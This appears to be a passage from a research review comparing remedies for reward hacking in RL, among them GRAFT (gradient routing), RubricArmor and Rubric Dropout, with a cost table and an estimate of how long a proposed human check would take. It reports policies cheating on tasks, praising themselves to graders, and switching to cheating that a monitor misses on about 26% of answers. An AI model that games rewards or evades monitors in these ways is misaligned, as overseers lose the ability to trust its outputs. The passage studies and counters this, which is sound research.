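Penalizing a known habit, as He and colleagues' added criteria do for self-praise, can push a model toward a version of it that the check misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by leaving the reward unchanged. Its method, GRAFT, gives the model two sets of extra parameters. When a monitor flags an answer as a hack, the update from that answer changes only the set that the developer will remove after training.

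On an arithmetic task with code, the monitor could detect only one of several ways to cheat. Penalizing that kind of cheating eliminated it, but the policy learned to cheat another way on about 26% of its answers. With GRAFT, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero after the removal, and the policy still solved more problems than before training. Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on code, arithmetic and toy tasks, not on rubric rewards. With rubrics, GRAFT would still need a monitor that catches at least some of the hacks, and self-praise is easier to catch than subtle errors of fact.

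### Choosing between the remedies

| Remedy | Added cost | Error it addresses | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric Dropout | almost none | slows exploitation of either error | none |
| RubricArmor | up to seven rounds of model calls per prompt, once | omissions and loose wording in the rubric, some grader error | none |
| Online Rubrics Elicitation | eight comparisons per prompt at every step | omissions in the rubric | none for the trained policies |
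| DynamicRubric | training a rubric writer, plus a new rubric for every group of answers | criteria that no longer separate answers | live test with users, figures withheld |
| Expert feedback | thousands of expert judgments | grader error | none, since a model played the expert |
| GRAFT | a monitor and extra parameters | any hack the monitor can partly detect | none, and no test with rubrics |

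Nobody has compared these remedies on the same policy, prompts and grader, so their gains don't show which works best. The choice depends first on whether the criteria or the grader is causing the problem. If the grading is sound but the answers still seem to get worse, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the strong grader, the developer needs different criteria, and training the grader to apply the old ones as an expert would not help. If a stronger judge rejects much of the credit that the grader gives, the developer should improve the grader first, because it could apply new criteria just as loosely.

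A developer could combine RubricArmor with Rubric Dropout, and using both would cost little more than using RubricArmor alone, because RubricArmor finishes before training starts and Rubric Dropout changes only how the reward adds up the verdicts. Rubric Dropout might work better on rubrics that RubricArmor has repaired, since RubricArmor tries to remove overlapping criteria.

Some trials had less reason than others to omit human ratings. Rubric Dropout, for example, could be checked without new training, using a blind comparison like the one Li and colleagues ran for their expert-aligned rubrics. Scientists could compare step-600 answers from the two 8-billion-parameter science policies, one trained with dropout and one without, and compare each with step-200 answers from the policy trained without dropout. With 100 questions and 10 minutes per comparison, all three sets would take 50 hours.
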